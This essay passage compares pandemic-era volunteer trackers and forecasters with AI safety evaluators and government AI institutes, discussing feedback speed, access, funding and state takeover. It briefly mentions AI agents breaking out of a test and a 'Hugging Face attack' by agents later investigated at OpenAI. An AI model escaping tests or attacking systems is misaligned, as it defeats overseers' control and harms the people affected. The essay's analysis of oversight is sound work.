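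Public health data were not secure either. An outside tracker can lose its data when governments publish less or a legal requirement to share data lapses, as well as when a company keeps them secret. Johns Hopkins University closed its global COVID-19 tracker in March 2023, partly because American states and counties had been publishing less data since 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *The world's leading COVID-19 tracker is closing down* (2023). The federal public health emergency expired that May. KFF Health News reported that the emergency had required laboratories, hospitals and local health departments to share data regularly, and that the federal government would lose some important figures without it.

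Advisers in both fields also get access in exchange for keeping much of what they learn confidential. Kulveit learned how the Czech government made decisions but can't tell readers much of it, and METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic.

### How quickly mistakes come to light

A bad AI forecast can look reasonable for a year, whereas one about an epidemic is visibly wrong within days or weeks. Suppose a forecaster expects infections to double every six days, but they double every three. After 12 days, they have doubled four times instead of twice, so there are four times as many as predicted.

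For an AI example, take someone who expected time horizons to keep doubling every seven months, as they had in METR's original study, when the true figure was 3.6 months. The forecast falls short by a factor of four, or two doublings, after:

2 ÷ (1/3.6 − 1/7) ≈ 15 months

| What the forecast covers | Expected doubling time | Actual doubling time | Time until the result is four times the forecast |
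|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 6 days | 3 days | 12 days |
| AI time horizons | 7 months | 3.6 months | About 15 months |

Measurement noise makes the wait longer. A developer may release three new models in those 15 months, and METR's margins of error for a single model can exceed a factor of four.

Policies are even harder to check than forecasts. A country that closed its schools could see within weeks whether infections slowed, though other causes might explain the change. A developer that adopts a stricter safety framework might go five years without a catastrophe, but it might also have done so without the framework.

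Fast feedback did not always correct people's errors during the pandemic. The forecasts of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research center, were among the most influential in the first wave, although Kulveit and Leech consider its record on COVID-19 notoriously poor. The Gates Foundation had committed at least $400 million to the institute. One reader defended the funding, arguing that a cautious donor could reasonably prefer an institute with a good record on other subjects to a new team with no record. Kulveit and Leech also criticize their own community for being slow to resume fairly safe activities, such as meeting outdoors, even after vaccination.

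AI groups now get some quick feedback as well. When an AI agent breaks out of a test, investigators can study what it did and the developer can repair the fault within weeks. This feedback helps with today's failures, but it is less useful for predicting how a much more capable model would behave.

### Missing services and unwelcome limits

The most successful pandemic groups often supplied something that nearly everyone wanted. VaccinateCA, a group of volunteers in California, helped people find sites that had vaccine. Sur and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, recall that clinics were throwing away doses at the end of the day because nobody was responsible for matching them with people who wanted them. VaccinateCA did not need to be officially appointed, and clinics had no reason to resist it.

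Some officials did resist outside scrutiny. Alexis Madrigal, a co-founder of the COVID Tracking Project, said the Trump administration had been "actively suppressing" some federal data, according to Axios' *Popular independent COVID tracker officially ends daily updates* (2021). But the volunteers could get data from the states instead, and no rich industry stood to lose billions of dollars if the public learned how many people were in the hospital.

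Some AI safety groups provide services that developers use and sometimes request, such as Epoch AI's data and METR's private advice on tests. Others ask a company to give up something valuable, as when an evaluator advises against a release or an advocacy group wants to ban unsafe models. The pandemic comparison is therefore more useful for trackers, and for evaluators who help a company with work it already wants to do, than for groups trying to restrain it.

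A group that supplies a popular service may still change little, because others are likely to supply it too. EpidemicForecasting built a database of government restrictions and released it at almost the same time as another Oxford team, whose office was a five-minute walk away. The other team had 100 volunteers and a better presentation, so EpidemicForecasting abandoned its database. It later doubted that decision, because the other team's data were hard to use for estimating which restrictions worked. Fewer groups volunteer to tell a powerful company something it doesn't want to hear, so an AI safety group that succeeds at this may make a larger difference.

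### Acting without permission

VaccinateCA's volunteers could begin as soon as they had telephones, and people could sew masks at home. The Seattle Flu Study tested its samples before anyone had authorized it to. Similarly, groups that track AI can study building permits or published scores without a developer's consent, and protesters and lawyers don't need that consent either.

Outsiders can test AI models without the developer's permission, but only to a limited extent. Anyone can pay to use a released model, though usually with the developer's safeguards switched on. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and test it freely. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two of the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. An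 evaluator who never asks a developer for access can therefore learn roughly what frontier models could do about half a year ago, at least in hacking, which would be too late to stop a dangerous release.

People also have fewer ways to protect themselves from AI than they had from the virus. A worried person in March 2020 could stay home or wear a mask, and each choice slightly slowed the spread. Avoiding AI products doesn't give a person comparable protection when an AI system attacks a hospital's computers.

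### Emergency-response teams

After the pandemic, some of the same people tried to prepare for the next crisis. *Case for emergency response teams* (2022), part of Kulveit's series, proposed a reserve of 30 to 50 people who could leave their jobs on two days' notice and would practice together for one or two weeks a year. A small permanent organization would watch for trouble, hold some money, and keep its legal paperwork in order so that it could hire people at once. The plan addressed a problem from June 2020, when EpidemicForecasting had a funder but no way to receive the money in time.

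The group, called ALERT, soon had initial funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, but then faded. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, revived the idea with small donations from other people in the field, and his version became Sentinel. *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, his appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, reports that his forecasters were doing well and that the emergency team had done one trial run, during Iran's attacks on Israel. But Sempere was much more confident about detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks ahead than about being able to do anything about it.

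A shortage of money made the imbalance worse. Sur and Sempere wrote in November 2025 that Sentinel had raised about $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget and had not funded its emergency response. It had cut back that work during the year. Sentinel now describes the team on its website as "somewhat inactive". Leech is on the team, and Vidur Kapur, another contributor to EpidemicForecasting, is one of Sentinel's forecasters.

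Sentinel therefore works mostly as a forecaster. Its free newsletter grew from 552 subscribers to 3,936 in a year, with readers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and in the US government. In an April 2026 issue, Sempere's *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* estimated a 14% chance that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year.

Sentinel reports that its forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.18. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. But as Sur and Sempere point out, Sentinel's score means little unless we know how hard the questions were.

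A good score would also not show that anyone acted on the forecasts. Sur and Sempere estimate that a fully funded Sentinel would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 0.035 percentage points (range 0.004 to 0.11), but they warn that this might be too optimistic. Sentinel's public record doesn't describe any government or developer changing a decision because of it, so the evidence of its influence is limited to readership and endorsements. Its strategy is to publish good material and let well-connected readers pass it on, which is nearly the opposite of Kulveit and Leech's advice to know the minister.

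It is also unclear what an emergency team for AI would do. A reader who asked this about ALERT in 2022 concluded that nobody had a good answer and that the group might resemble existing AI policy organizations. Another reader noted that people in those organizations already gathered informally when a government announced new AI rules.

After the Hugging Face attack, a small team of outside experts investigated the agents' behavior on site at OpenAI, but they started weeks later because OpenAI had to invite them first. Reservists who could travel on two days' notice would have faced the same wait. For AI emergencies, a right of entry agreed in advance would probably save more time than a list of volunteers.

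### When the state takes over

The COVID Tracking Project stopped because its leaders thought the government could finally do the work. According to Axios, they considered closing every few months, and each time found the federal data too patchy. In early 2021 they pointed to three improvements: federal hospital data, the CDC's vaccine tracker, and its county-level test results. They still thought the data were incomplete, but they saw persuasive evidence that the agencies were now able and willing to fix the remaining problems.

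In their closing announcement, the project's leaders also argued that compiling national health data was properly a job for federal agencies, which had more complete information than volunteers and could require states to meet at least some standards. The agencies lost part of that advantage two years later, when the emergency rules expired. The leaders could hardly have kept hundreds of volunteers copying numbers in case this happened, but their experience suggests that outsiders should check whether the government's new powers are permanent before they leave.

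AI groups have kept growing while governments built institutes. Neither Epoch AI nor METR appears to have said what a government would have to do for the organization to close. An organization with paid staff and large grants has reasons to continue that tired volunteers don't have, but the condition of the government institutes is a better reason to carry on.

Britain has come closest to taking over the technical work. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, publishes its own report on AI trends, and has run large experiments, published in *Science*, on how AI models persuade people. It can now do most of what the government needed ARC Evals for in 2023. But developers cooperate with it largely through agreements, such as the research partnership it recently expanded with Google DeepMind. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute keeps Britain in touch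 with AI development in the US and China but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The following day the government announced a package of AI measures, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists keeping the country safe from threats as one of the package's aims.

The American government has several tools but has told the public little about how it uses them:

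- **The testing center.** It no longer publishes its research. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
- **A new evaluation platform.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, introduced it in July. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it grades models in selected areas using exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train on the questions beforehand.
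- **A testing framework.** The White House finalized rules for testing frontier models in August, but they are voluntary, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had not released them.

This secrecy gives outside evaluators a role even if federal tests are excellent. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that Americans should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of on evidence they can verify. The COVID Tracking Project's leaders could judge federal data themselves because the agencies published it.

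The EU has the strongest legal powers because its AI Office can enforce the AI Act against developers, which no outside group could do. But its small evaluation unit may have to oversee dozens of models, so the office will probably keep hiring outside experts for some time.

A government that wanted AI evaluators to follow the COVID Tracking Project's example would need the legal power to inspect developers and a habit of publishing what it found. The EU has much of that power, and Britain has much of that habit. Even with both, some outsiders would still have reason to check the official findings, because governments use AI themselves and want their own companies to succeed.
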